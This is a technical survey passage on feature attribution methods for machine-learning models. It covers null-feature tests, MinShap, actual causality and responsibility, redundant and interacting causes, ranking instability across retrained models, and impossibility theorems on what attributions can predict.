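Nobody knows in advance which pixels are null in a network trained on photographs. In *Do Explanations Explain?*, Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) solved this by constructing null features for a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

They began with an image of random noise and placed two patches in it. With the network's weights fixed, they adjusted the pixels of one patch to raise the score of some class A. They adjusted the other patch to raise the score of a different class B, but without affecting the score of A. If F is the network's score for A, the second patch had to minimise

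(loss for B) + [F(both patches) − F(patch A)]² + [F(patch B) − F(noise)]²

The squared terms penalise any effect of patch B on the score of A, whether patch A is present or not. With two features, there are no other sets to check. The researchers also moved the patches during the optimisation so that the result wouldn't depend on their position.

They generated 1,000 images for randomly chosen classes, explained the score of A in each, and measured how much of the attribution fell on patch B. The table includes two other experiments. In one, they used a single patch that was null for a second class and measured how similarly a method treated the patch when explaining each class. In the other, they used two patches, either of which was enough to produce the same output, and measured the correlation between their attributions across images.

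| Method | Null patch (lower is better) | One patch, two classes (lower is better) | Two sufficient patches (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremal perturbation | 0.047 | 0.759 | −0.680 |
| GradCAM | 0.135 | 0.050 | 0.243 |
| Information bottleneck | 0.211 | 0.295 | −0.223 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.534 | 0.759 | 0.212 |
| Gradient | 0.835 | 0.684 | 0.310 |
| DeepSHAP | 1.03 | 0.934 | 0.221 |

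Extremal perturbation searches for the smallest region that preserves the prediction. GradCAM combines the activations of a late layer, weighted by gradients, into a coarse map. The information bottleneck method replaces internal features with noise and keeps those necessary for the prediction.

Extremal perturbation did best at avoiding the null patch, but only when the image also contained a relevant patch. When the image had only one patch, the method tended to select it even for the class to which that patch was null. When two patches were each sufficient, it tended to select one and leave out the other, so a feature that can produce the output by itself may get almost no credit. GradCAM was the only method that did well in both tests with a null patch.

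Its success may depend on using a late layer. Khakzar and colleagues applied a variant, GradCAM++, to different groups of layers in a network. Its score on the null patch was 0.453 for the last group and 0.827 for the first, which gives more detailed maps.

Khakzar and colleagues describe the null-patch score as a share of the total attribution, but the scores are more useful for ranking methods than as percentages. DeepSHAP scored 1.03, and a share can't exceed 1 unless some attributions are negative. FullGrad scored 1.00, which as a share would mean that the null patch received all the attribution, yet the researchers conclude that FullGrad highlights all features. In the test with two sufficient patches, a high correlation doesn't prove that a method treats the patches equally. A method that always gave one patch twice as much attribution as the other would have a correlation of 1.

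A more basic problem is that the patches may not have been null. Khakzar and colleagues write that their framework "guarantees" this, but the optimisation only penalises an effect on class A, and they don't report how large the remaining effects were. Even if a patch has no overall effect, its individual pixels may have one. For example, half of them could raise the score of A by 3 while the other half lower it by 3. A method that ignores signs would then report a large attribution, which would be right about the pixels. In the thesis, Khakzar makes the related point that a region's Shapley value generally differs from the sum of its pixels' Shapley values.

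The patch is also null only relative to noise. Integrated gradients with a black baseline estimates the effect of replacing black pixels with the patch, which may be large, and the paper doesn't state which baseline it used. Even a noise baseline wouldn't guarantee a score of zero, because a null player can have an effect along the path, as in the example with x2·(1 − x2). The gradient describes the effect of small changes to the patch, which can matter even if replacing the whole patch with noise does not. The gradient's score of 0.835 shows that a gradient map doesn't reliably identify which patch produced the output, but it doesn't show that the slopes are wrong.

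The evidence against DeepSHAP is stronger, because its justification comes from Shapley's axioms. Sundararajan and Najmi explain that DeepSHAP can lose the axioms' guarantees because it applies the Shapley value one layer at a time, which makes the result depend on how the network arranges its calculation. For x1·x2·x3, with every feature at 1 and a baseline of 0, the Shapley values are 1/3 each. If the network multiplies x1 by x2 first, DeepSHAP gives (¼, ¼, ½).

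### Simulations with several kinds of null feature

With simulated data, the features that should score zero are known for every criterion. *Null importance* generates data from ten sets of rules, each with 18 features, 12 of which are pure noise. The table describes six kinds of feature found among the other six columns and shows whether each kind is null.

| Feature | Function ignores it | No change in risk | Conditionally independent | No causal effect | No association by itself |
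|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member of an exclusive-or pair | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Noisy copy of a feature in the formula | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Noisy reading of a hidden cause | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Early link in a causal chain | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Ready-made square, linear models only | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Feature that changes only the outcome's spread | yes | yes | no | no | no |

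Every pair of criteria disagrees about at least one of these features.

The first row differs from the paper, which lists exclusive-or features as causally relevant. Under the paper's own definition they are causally null, because setting one feature alone leaves the distribution of the outcome unchanged. The definition averages over the other feature, so it misses their effect on individual cases. Finding causes that work in combination requires a stricter criterion for calling a feature null, such as having no effect at any setting of the other features.

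The researchers measured the share of total importance that each method assigned to features that were null under each criterion. Correlation gave importance to noisy copies and to early links in the chains. Knockoffs, which compare each feature with a synthetic imitation, pushed the importance of noisy copies towards zero, and did so more reliably with more data. SAGE, which applies the Shapley formula to predictive risk, did worst at ignoring the early links in the chains, because those links improve prediction whenever later ones are absent. LOCO should in principle detect features that interact, but it missed them because the fitted models failed to learn the interactions.

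Integrated gradients, permutation importance and a measure of how much the average prediction varies with a feature all credited the features that the formula uses. This is partly because the researchers gave these methods the true formula instead of a trained model, so a feature the formula doesn't use was certain to get zero.

The design probably also hides a weakness of the average-prediction measure. When the output is the product of two independent features that each average zero, the true average prediction doesn't change with either feature. In a finite sample, it changes slightly with each of them by chance, but not at all with a feature that isn't in the formula. Because the comparison used shares of the total, the interacting features could receive all the credit even though these changes are tiny.

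### Replacing the average with the minimum

If averaging a feature's contributions over sets is the problem, combining them differently may help. *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) takes their minimum. The method is for selecting features for a model, so v(S) measures how well the best model using only the features in S predicts the outcome.

They illustrate the difference with a chain, X1 → X2 → X3 → Y, in which each variable equals the one before it plus noise of variance 1, and X1 also has variance 1. X3 makes the other features redundant, but ordinary Shapley values still credit them. This table shows how much squared error each feature removes in each order:

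| Order of arrival | X1 | X2 | X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1, X2, X3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X1, X3, X2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| X2, X1, X3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| X2, X3, X1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| X3, X1, X2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| X3, X2, X1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **2/6** | **5/6** | **11/6** |
| **Minimum (MinShap)** | **0** | **0** | **1** |

MinShap selects only X3, which is right for someone who wants the smallest set of features that predicts equally well, but wrong for someone looking for causes to act on, since changing X1 also changes Y.

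The method assumes that if a feature adds nothing to a set S, it also adds nothing to any larger set containing S. This assumption is called null monotonicity. It implies that if a feature's minimum contribution is zero, the feature adds nothing when all the others are available. Conversely, if a feature adds nothing when all the others are available, its minimum contribution is zero. This holds without null monotonicity, provided that contributions can't be negative, because the set of all the other features is one of the sets we take the minimum over.

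Exclusive-or violates the assumption. Each feature adds nothing by itself but becomes essential once the other is available, so MinShap gives both zero.

Zheng and Raskutti argue that null monotonicity holds if the outcome doesn't cause any feature and the data contain no independence that the causal graph doesn't imply, which excludes exclusive-or. But the graph X1 → X2 ← X3 → Y can satisfy both conditions and still violate null monotonicity. X1 alone is useless for predicting Y, but it becomes useful once we know X2, because it shows how much of X2 comes from X3.

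The conclusion holds here because X1 becomes useless again when we also know X3. But if the data contain only X1 and X2, X1 is a suppressor. MinShap gives X1 a score of zero because it is useless alone, although removing it would make predictions worse. It is therefore safer to treat null monotonicity as an assumption about the data.

Zheng and Raskutti tested MinShap on four simulated models with 20 features and 3,000 samples, each repeated 100 times. MinShap selected the relevant features more accurately than LOCO, Lasso and a test based on the covariance of prediction errors. Its selections also varied less between runs than LOCO's. In one model, the average overlap between the features selected in two runs was 0.98 for MinShap and 0.71 for LOCO, where 1 means identical selections. Running LOCO on many subsamples and keeping the features it selected most often matched MinShap's accuracy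 in three of the four models, but took much longer. In at least two of the models, every feature in an interaction also carried some information by itself, so these results provide little evidence about cases like exclusive-or.

In the simulations in *Null importance*, MinShap gave every feature zero when the signal consisted only of interactions. It did the same when each relevant feature had a noisy copy, but for a different reason. A feature with a close copy adds only a little when the copy is present, and estimates of that small amount vary from sample to sample. The lowest of many such estimates is likely to be zero or below even if the true contribution is positive.

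The problem also appeared in real data. The researchers applied 12 methods to 461 tumour samples, each with 300 measurements of genes and proteins, to explain a model that distinguishes two types of cancer. MinShap gave all 300 features a score of zero. Most features were strongly correlated with at least one other, and the median of each feature's highest correlation was 0.72. The measurements were still informative, since the model used them to predict the cancer type much better than chance.

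*Min-Marginal Power Indices for Multi-Objective Feature Selection* (Shi and Zhao, 2026) uses a feature's minimum marginal contribution to find harmful features. Adding a feature can't make the best possible model worse, but it can make a model fitted to limited data worse. The paper calls a set of features acceptable if a model trained on it scores at least 95% as well as one trained on all the features. A feature is "harmful" if adding it ever turns an acceptable set into an unacceptable one, and "decisive" if adding it always turns an unacceptable set into an acceptable one. All other features are "neutral", though they can still be useful. For example, if two features are copies and either one is enough for an acceptable model, both are neutral.

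A single example proves that a feature is harmful in this sense, but failing to find one in a sample of sets doesn't prove that it isn't. Shi and Zhao therefore remove harmful features only if the smaller model also does well on validation data. On Madelon, a dataset of mostly irrelevant features, they removed 44 of 100 features on average, and the test score rose from 0.788 to 0.792. Removing the same number at random lowered it to 0.714. But removing the features with the smallest average SHAP values raised it to 0.799, and across six datasets Shi and Zhao found no significant difference between the methods.

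## Dividing credit among redundant or interacting causes

Removing a feature may leave the output unchanged because the model ignores it, or because another feature is enough to produce the same output. Suppose a bank flags some loan applications for a manual check. Let x1 be 1 if the applicant has missed a payment, and x2 be 1 if the bank can't confirm the applicant's income. An OR rule flags applications with either problem, while an AND rule flags only those with both. Both rules output 1 for an applicant with both problems and 0 for the baseline, an applicant with neither.

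| Measure for each input | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Drop when it alone is removed | 0 | 1 |
| Rise when it alone is added to the baseline | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ |

With two features, the Shapley value is the average of the first two rows, so it is the same under both rules. But clearing up one problem removes the applicant's flag only under the AND rule.

Integrated gradients also doesn't distinguish OR from AND. If we write OR as x1 + x2 − x1·x2 and AND as x1·x2, it gives ½ to each input in both cases. The slopes at (1, 1) do differ, at 0 for OR and 1 for AND, but a feature that the model ignores also has a slope of 0.

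### Actual causes and degrees of responsibility

Lawyers often use a "but-for" test, under which one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. Under the OR rule, neither problem passes this test, so the flag would have no cause. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2005) discusses a similar case in which two fires advance on a house and the first to arrive burns it down. Most people would call that fire the cause, even though the other would have destroyed the house anyway.

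They solve this by applying the but-for test under a contingency, a situation in which some other variables have changed. They allow only contingencies that don't interfere with the process that actually produced the outcome. In the OR case, if the bank had confirmed the applicant's income, the flag would have depended on the missed payment, so the missed payment counts as an actual cause. The unconfirmed income counts as one by the same argument. In the AND case, both inputs pass the test without any contingency.

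Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn this into a number. If k is the smallest number of other variables that must change before the outcome depends on a given cause, the cause's degree of responsibility is

1 / (k + 1)

and anything that isn't a cause gets 0. Under the OR rule, one other input must change, so each input gets ½. Under the AND rule, none has to change, so each gets 1.

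Their main example is an election. If a candidate wins 11–0, five voters must switch before any other vote is decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, every winning vote is decisive and has a responsibility of 1. With a baseline of no votes for the candidate, each voter's Shapley value would be 1/11 in the first case, and each winning voter's would be 1/6 in the second. The Shapley values have to add up to 1, whereas the responsibilities add up to 11/6 and 6. Responsibility can distinguish OR from AND because it doesn't satisfy completeness.

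Researchers also use responsibility to explain classifiers. *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes* (2020) compares a responsibility-based score with SHAP. Unlike SHAP scores, a degree of responsibility can't be negative, so it doesn't show evidence against the prediction. *Attribution-Scores in Data Management and Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) extends the idea to features with more than two values. Computing the score requires only the classifier's outputs, but *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) notes that it is intractable in general, even when every feature is binary.

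The definition of an actual cause is disputed. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) allows a contingency to hold variables only at their actual values, so under OR one can no longer suppose that the bank had confirmed the income. The cause is then the pair of problems, and each problem is only part of it. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) shows that the version of responsibility based on this definition still gives each input ½ under OR and 1 under AND. *What caused what?* (2017) defends a rival account in which the pair is the cause under AND, while under OR the cause is one input or the other and there is no fact about which one. One way to understand the disagreement is that undoing an OR requires changing both inputs, while producing an AND requires both to be present.

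### The order in which a program checks its inputs

Sometimes a redundant input plays no part in what happened. In an example that Halpern discusses, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. The bottle breaks if either throws, so the outcome is the OR of the two throws. Yet only Suzy's throw broke the bottle. To represent the difference between the throws, we need extra variables for whether each rock hit the bottle. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock never hit it, the outcome depends on Suzy's throw.

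*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) gives a lending example. A bank rejects all women and checks only men's credit. It rejects Alice, who has bad credit. Changing only her credit wouldn't help, and changing only her gender wouldn't either, because she would then fail the credit check. SHAP tends to split the responsibility about evenly between her gender and her credit. But the bank never looked at her credit. If we hold fixed the fact that she didn't fail a credit check, the decision depends on her gender alone.

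Urbaniak and colleagues blame SHAP's answer on its reliance on correlations. A more basic obstacle is that the bank's rule treats its two inputs symmetrically. It approves people who are male and have good credit, and a second bank that checked credit first and gender afterwards would make the same decisions. At the second bank, Alice's credit would be the actual cause, but a method that uses only the function f cannot distinguish the two banks.

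DeepLIFT can give different scores to two networks with the same outputs. Alice's case shows that this is a weakness, as we called it earlier, only for some questions. The order of the checks matters if we want to know how a particular decision came about, as a court might. A neural network that processes all its inputs at once may have no such order.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Under OR, each input is sufficient for the flag but not necessary, while under AND each is necessary but not sufficient. Pearl expressed necessity and sufficiency as probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that removing the feature would remove the output, among cases where both are present. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the output, among cases where both are absent.

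Suppose that a proportion p of all applicants have an income the bank can't confirm, independently of whether they have missed a payment. For the missed payment, the probabilities are:

| Probability | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | 1 − p | 1 |
| Sufficiency | 1 | p |
| Necessity and sufficiency together | 1 − p | p |

The last row is the probability that the flag would be present with the missed payment and absent without it. If p = ½, the values in the first two rows differ clearly between the rules, but the last row is ½ for both. Combining necessity and sufficiency into one number can therefore hide the same difference that the Shapley value hides.

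*Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2024) uses a combined score of this kind. In one example, the model outputs 1 if x1 − x2 is greater than 1, the input is (1, 1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0, 0). Every mixture of the input and baseline gives an output of 0, so all three features have Shapley values of zero, even though the model uses x1 and ignores x3. The paper's method also tests inputs near the one being explained, so it can give x1 a positive score, but it always gives x3 zero.

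One method defines necessity and sufficiency in terms of a change in the prediction, which reverses the roles they have when explaining the prediction itself. Under AND, removing one input is sufficient to change the output but not necessary, because removing the other would also change it. Under OR, removing one input is necessary but not sufficient, because the other must be removed too. Comparing two such scores therefore requires knowing whether each explains the presence of an output or a change in it.

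### Whether there is a fact about how much each cause contributed

In *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes* (1974), the geneticist Richard Lewontin argued that some questions about the size of a contribution have no answer. If two people build a wall by each laying bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each laid, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it makes no sense to ask how much of the wall each built. Lewontin was criticizing attempts to divide a trait between genes and environment when the effect of each depends on the other.

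In *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988), the philosopher Elliott Sober distinguished the question of whether a cause made a difference from the question of how much of the effect it contributed. He argued that the second question has an answer only if the causes combine in a suitable way, as forces on an object do when they add up.

The first loan example, f = 3·x1 + x1·x2, contains both kinds of case. Three of the applicant's five points come from income alone, and two require both features. According to this argument, nothing about the model or the applicant determines how much of those two points came from income. The Shapley value splits them equally because of its symmetry condition, which is a convention for sharing credit.

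Defenders of sharing rules can accept all of this. Partners who earn money together have to divide it even if no fact settles who earned what, and Shapley's conditions are a reasonable basis for dividing it. A rule may also help to rank causes. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) grants that a particular responsibility value may have no meaning by itself, but holds that such values can still rank events by causal relevance.

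The ranking of the features also depends on the rule. Suppose the output is 1 if either x1 or x2 is on, plus 0.4 if x3 is on, and all three are on. The Shapley values are (½, ½, 0.4), which rank x3 last, but the removal effects are (0, 0, 0.4), which rank it first. Turning off x3 is the only way to lower the output by changing a single feature. I think the reply succeeds when something has to be shared out, but it doesn't support claims like "income caused 80% of this score". It would be more accurate to report that income accounts for three points by itself and that two more depend on both features.

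### Why one score per feature is not enough

Sensitivity-n requires the scores of any n features to add up to the effect of removing those features together. The scores would have to add up to 1 under both OR and AND, yet each score would have to be 0 under OR and 1 under AND.

Ancona and colleagues prove that five attribution methods satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n only if the model is linear, or behaves linearly on the task in question, in which case the methods also give identical scores. The five are slope times input, integrated gradients, the basic form of relevance propagation, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule and removing one feature at a time. The condition is this strict because an attribution has too few scores to match the effect of removing every possible set of features. With 20 features, there are 1,048,575 non-empty sets to remove but only 20 scores.

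A single method can pass under the slightly weaker condition that the effects of removing individual features add up to the effect of removing them together. For f = x1² + x2² with a zero baseline, the individual effects are x1² and x2², and the effect of removing both features is x1² + x2². A method can therefore pass when features have curved effects, but not when they interact.

Ancona and colleagues also measured how far real networks depart from this ideal. For each set size, they removed 100 random sets of features from an input, calculated the correlation between the drop in output and the sum of the removed features' scores, and averaged the results over 1,000 inputs. Scores from removing one feature at a time correlated perfectly with the drop for single features, but the correlation fell steadily as the sets grew. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT were better at capturing the joint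 effects of many features. On a shallow network that judged film reviews, all the methods agreed and the correlation was close to its maximum at almost every size, so each word contributed nearly independently of its context.

An image of a handwritten zero illustrates how redundancy affects the scores. Integrated gradients gave high scores to pixels in the empty middle of the digit, but scoring each pixel by removing it alone did not. When the researchers deleted pixels in order of their scores, the ranking from single removals changed the output faster at first, but integrated gradients overtook it after about 20 pixels. The researchers suggest that no central pixel mattered much by itself but that several together did.

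### Splitting a feature changes its share

Attributions also depend on what we count as one feature. For f = x1·x2 at (1, 1), with a zero baseline, the Shapley values are ½ each. Suppose we instead record x1 as two parts, a and b, which must both be present, so that f = a·b·x2. Each of the three inputs then gets 1/3, so the parts of x1 get 2/3 in total, even though only our description of the input has changed. If x1 were split into ten required parts, they would get 10/11 in total.

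Splitting can also reduce a feature's share. The table gives the total Shapley value of x1 when all inputs are on.

| Description of x1 | x1 AND x2 | x1 OR x2 |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two parts, both required | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Two parts, either one enough | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Suppose a text classifier responds only when a review contains both "New York" and "hotel". "New York" gets half the credit if it is a single feature, and two-thirds if "New" and "York" are separate features. Similarly, if an image network needs every pixel of two objects, one with 90 pixels and the other with 10, the larger object gets 90% of the credit when each pixel is a feature and 50% when each object is a single patch. Real networks rarely need every pixel, so the direction and size of the effect of grouping features are hard to predict.

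Patch size also affects the attributions when we remove parts of an image. In one example from Ancona and colleagues, covering the image with grey squares highlighted the main subject only when the squares were large. Small squares leave most of an object visible, and the remaining pixels may be enough for the network to recognise it. This is another OR case, like Khakzar and colleagues' test with two patches that were each sufficient.

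Judgements about actual causes also depend on how the situation is described. Halpern considers a forest fire where lightning struck and an arsonist dropped a match, either of which was enough to start it. If we add a variable for "a match but no lightning", lightning becomes the only cause under the revised definition, and the match is no longer even part of a cause. Halpern and Pearl regard this kind of dependence as an advantage because it focuses debate on which description is better. For attribution, a sensible unit is one the user can understand or change, such as a whole phrase or object. The user should choose it before calculating the scores, because adding up the scores of its parts afterwards gives a different answer.

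### Equally accurate models that divide credit differently

When features are correlated, the division of credit can also depend on which model training happens to produce. If x2 is almost a copy of x1, the functions x1, x2 and ½·x1 + ½·x2 make nearly the same predictions, and chance may determine which of them training produces. Marginal Shapley values would correctly divide the credit differently for each function.

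Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of features can avoid this problem. They define three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places one feature above another whenever the first has the higher attribution in that model.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that training might produce.
- It is complete if it decides every pair of features. (This has nothing to do with completeness in the sense of scores that add up.)

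The theorem assumes only the Rashomon property, which holds when, for any two features in a correlated group, the first has a higher attribution than the second in some model and a lower one in another.

The proof uses two such features and two models, with a different feature more important in each model. A complete ranking must put one feature first, and a stable ranking must keep that order for both models, so the ranking isn't faithful to one of them. Caraker and colleagues also verified the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

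Whether the theorem matters in practice depends on how often its assumption is true. Caraker and colleagues derive the assumption for features with symmetric roles in the data, when the training method is random and isn't built to favor any of them. Correlation alone doesn't make the assumption true. For example, if Y = 10·X1 + X2, and the features have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, linear regressions trained on plenty of data will all rank X1 first.

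Their evidence suggests that instability is common but often milder than in the symmetric case, where retraining reverses a pair's order half the time. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings. They consider this an underestimate because the survey could easily miss moderate instability. On a breast cancer dataset, one pair of features changed order in 48% of comparisons between retrained models. In simulated data, the rate for correlated pairs was 16–19%.

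They also predict how unequally models treat correlated features. By their formula, gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another, should use the leading feature 1/(1 − ρ²) times as often as a partner with correlation ρ. At ρ = 0.9 this ratio is 5.3, but in their experiments it was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth. The theorem doesn't rely on this formula.

There are several ways out, each of which gives up something:

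- Explain one model and accept that the ranking may change after retraining. This suits a bank that has to explain a decision by the model it actually used.
- Average the attributions over many models and allow ties. Caraker and colleagues' method, DASH, averages the sizes of SHAP scores. With 25 models, it cut the rate of reversals in the simulations to 3–4%.
- Rank only the pairs whose order is clear. A method based on confidence intervals had even fewer reversals, but it left almost half the pairs undecided.
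- Use a training procedure that always produces the same model or has a fixed preference between features. This makes the ranking repeatable, but the preference may have no basis in the data.

When two features are exact copies, conditional Shapley values give both the same score in every model. The scores are stable, but they don't rank one feature above the other.

Caraker and colleagues call the averaged ranking an explanation of what a class of models learns, rather than what one model learned. If two models rely on different features, faithful attributions should differ, so instability isn't necessarily an error. A tie in the averaged ranking between income and a correlated measure of debt suggests that the data don't favour either one, but an applicant can't learn from it which of them the bank's model used.

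### Scoring sets and interactions

The simplest way to distinguish OR from AND is to report the first two rows of the opening table instead of their average. For n features, this takes only 2n + 2 runs of the model. But it can miss interactions among three or more features. Suppose the output is 1 when at least two of three inputs are on, and 0 otherwise. If all three are on, neither removing one of them nor adding one to the baseline changes the output.

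Another option is to give the interaction a score of its own:

f(both) − f(x1 only) − f(x2 only) + f(neither)

This is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for AND and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for OR. The score is positive when the features' joint effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects, and negative when the features are redundant. Adding the score to the separate effects gives the whole output of 1, as 0 + 0 + 1 for AND and 1 + 1 − 1 for OR.

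With more features, we can average this difference over subsets of the other features, as the Shapley value does for single features. However, an image with 10,000 pixels has almost 50 million pairs. Averaging can also hide effects that cancel, as it can for single features. For f = x1·x2·(1 − 2·x3), the interaction between x1 and x2 is 1 when x3 is off and −1 when x3 is on, so the average is zero.

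Oesterle, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Single-Feature Importance with ICECREAM*, score whole sets of features directly. If y is the actual output, the score of a set C is

1 − log P(Y = y | do(C)) / log P(Y = y)

where do(C) sets the features in C to their actual values and leaves the others to vary. The score is 1 if those values guarantee the output, 0 if they make it no more likely, and negative if they make it less likely. The method then looks for the smallest sets with a score close to 1. For the flagged application, it would return two sets of one feature each under OR and one set of two features under AND.

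These scores also depend on how common each feature is. If 10% of applicants have missed a payment and 80% have an unconfirmed income, then under the AND rule the missed payment scores about 0.9 and the unconfirmed income about 0.1. The two are equally necessary, but the rarer one better explains why this application stands out.

Oesterle and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicts credit risk from 21 features. For one applicant, it found that fixing age group, housing and job status was enough to keep the prediction at "high risk" while the other 18 features varied at random. Fixing the top three SHAP features instead made the prediction less stable. But the top SHAP features did about as well on average across all applicants for whom the method found a set of at most four features, so the main benefit was knowing how many features were enough. The method's advantage was clearer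 in a simulated computer system with ten services, where the researchers knew which errors had caused each failure. When at least three errors combined to cause a failure, the method identified them almost every time, while the accuracy of methods that score errors individually fell sharply.

The search can take a lot of computation, because 21 features form 7,546 sets of up to four features and more than two million sets in total. The method also returns only the smallest sufficient sets, so it can miss a larger set that would have produced the same output on its own. In its current form, it can't explain a continuous output such as a price.

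Searching for actual causes also takes a lot of computation. Woydt and colleagues' algorithm is guaranteed to find all of them, but they demonstrate it only on systems of up to 15 variables. Even deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard for some very simple classifiers, according to *Shapley Revisited* (2025), so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. Any score that is zero exactly when a feature is irrelevant must be at least as hard to compute.

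Urbaniak and colleagues replace the exhaustive search with random sampling. Their method averages over many choices of which variables to hold fixed, instead of searching for one that reveals a dependence. In a simulated system, its scores agreed with the results of actual causality in all ten comparisons, and in Alice's case it ranks gender above credit. But it requires a causal model of the whole process, and the user must decide how much weight to give each choice. If the choices that reveal a dependence are rare, sampling can miss them, and finding them may take as long as the exhaustive search.

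## Whether an attribution predicts the effect of changing an input

People often use attributions to decide how to act. A rejected loan applicant who sees a large score for income may conclude that a higher income would help. A developer who sees a score of zero for a watermark may conclude that removing it wouldn't change the prediction. Both are predictions about how changing the model's input would affect its output. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for a large family of methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP, such predictions can be no more reliable than guesses.

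### The test

Suppose a user has the attribution for an input but can't run the model. The user must decide between two hypotheses about how the output changes when one feature moves within some distance of its current value. For example, one hypothesis might be that a slightly higher income raises the output, and the other that it lowers it. The user decides by applying a rule to the attribution, such as "answer 'raises' if the score for income is positive". The rule may involve chance.

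The true-positive rate is the probability that the user answers "raises" when the output rises, and the true-negative rate is the probability that the user answers "lowers" when it falls. Both rates are guarantees because each is the lowest such probability across all the models the user considers possible.

A user who ignores the attribution and answers "raises" with probability p has a true-positive rate of p and a true-negative rate of 1 − p. Random guessing can therefore produce any pair of rates that add up to 1. An attribution helps the user do better than guessing only if some rule for using it makes the two rates add up to more than 1, and a perfect rule would bring the sum to 2.

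### The theorem and its proof

According to the theorem, no rule beats random guessing if the attribution method is complete and linear. The theorem assumes that the possible models include piecewise linear functions, which ReLU networks can compute, and that the baseline isn't confined to the neighbourhood that the question is about.

For example, two functions might each have a single feature with baseline 0 and input 1. The first falls from 0 to −0.2 at x = 0.8 and then rises with slope 1. The second is the negative of the first.

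| x | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 (input) | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

With only one feature, completeness requires a score of f(1) − f(0), which is 0 for both functions. Yet raising x from 1 to 1.1 raises one function's output and lowers the other's. The prediction doesn't distinguish the functions either, because both output 0 at x = 1.

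Nonzero scores have the same problem. The function f = x has a score of 1, and so does a function that climbs to 1.2 at x = 0.8 and then falls with slope −1, even though raising x from its current value lowers the second function's output.

The general proof uses the same trick, with models that add up a separate function of each feature. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* proves that if an attribution method satisfies completeness and gives zero to every feature a function ignores, the score it gives the feature in a single-feature function must be the change in that function's output between baseline and input. By linearity, a feature's score in a sum of such functions is the change in its own function's output.

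For any behaviour near the input and any score c, we can draw a curve for the feature that behaves that way near the input, then bends outside the neighbourhood so that its value at the baseline is c lower than at the input. The score is c whatever the curve does near the input. So two models can have identical attributions even though, near the input, one model's output rises and the other's falls. If the user's rule answers "raises" with probability p for that attribution, it is right with probability p about the first model and 1 − p about the second, so the two guarantees can't add up to more than 1.

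The construction also shows why the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood. If the baseline were 0.95 instead of 0, the scores would be 0.05 and −0.05, and their signs would show the direction. The theorem applies to exact scores, so computing them more accurately would not affect it.

### What the gradient guarantees

The two functions in the table have slopes of 1 and −1 at the input, so the gradient can be used to distinguish them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient succeeds where complete and linear methods fail, if the change in the feature is small enough.

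How small the change must be depends on the model. For the first function, the slope correctly predicts a drop of 0.2 if x falls to 0.8. If x falls to 0, the slope predicts a drop of 1, but the output doesn't change. Another function could have its bend at 0.999, so no fixed size of change is small enough for every model.

If curvature is limited so that the slope never changes faster than M per unit of x, using the slope s to predict the effect of a change h gives an error of at most M·h²/2. The slope therefore gives the right direction for any change smaller than 2·|s|/M. With a slope of 1 and M = 10, that covers changes of less than 0.2.

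Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, studied how such limits affect several kinds of explanation. They start with all the functions in a class that agree with the model's prediction at the input, then keep only those that would also have the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining functions are less able, as a group, to fit random labels than the full set.

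By this definition, the gradient is not informative if the model could be any differentiable function, because one can change a function's slope at a single point while hardly changing the function anywhere else. The gradient becomes informative if both the slope and how fast it changes are limited, but not if only the slope is.

This doesn't contradict the gradient's success in Bilodeau and colleagues' test. The gradient at x determines the effect of small enough changes to x. Günther and colleagues ask whether it also constrains the model's behaviour at other points, and without a limit on curvature it doesn't.

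They also suggest that developers publish, along with the gradient, a radius around the input and a maximum rate at which the gradient changes within it. If the slopes are also limited overall, that is enough to make the explanation informative, and a user could apply the formula above to find which changes have effects that can be safely predicted.

### Models with limited curvature

The theorem is a worst-case result, and its proof uses deliberately constructed functions. Supporters of contribution methods can reply that real models may not behave like these functions. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* similarly attributes impossibility results to overly general assumptions.

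It supports this with a positive result. For smooth models, any complete, linear method that gives zero to unused features produces scores equal to slope times the change from the baseline, plus a remainder. Under a further continuity condition, the remainder is small if the model has little curvature and zero if the model is linear.

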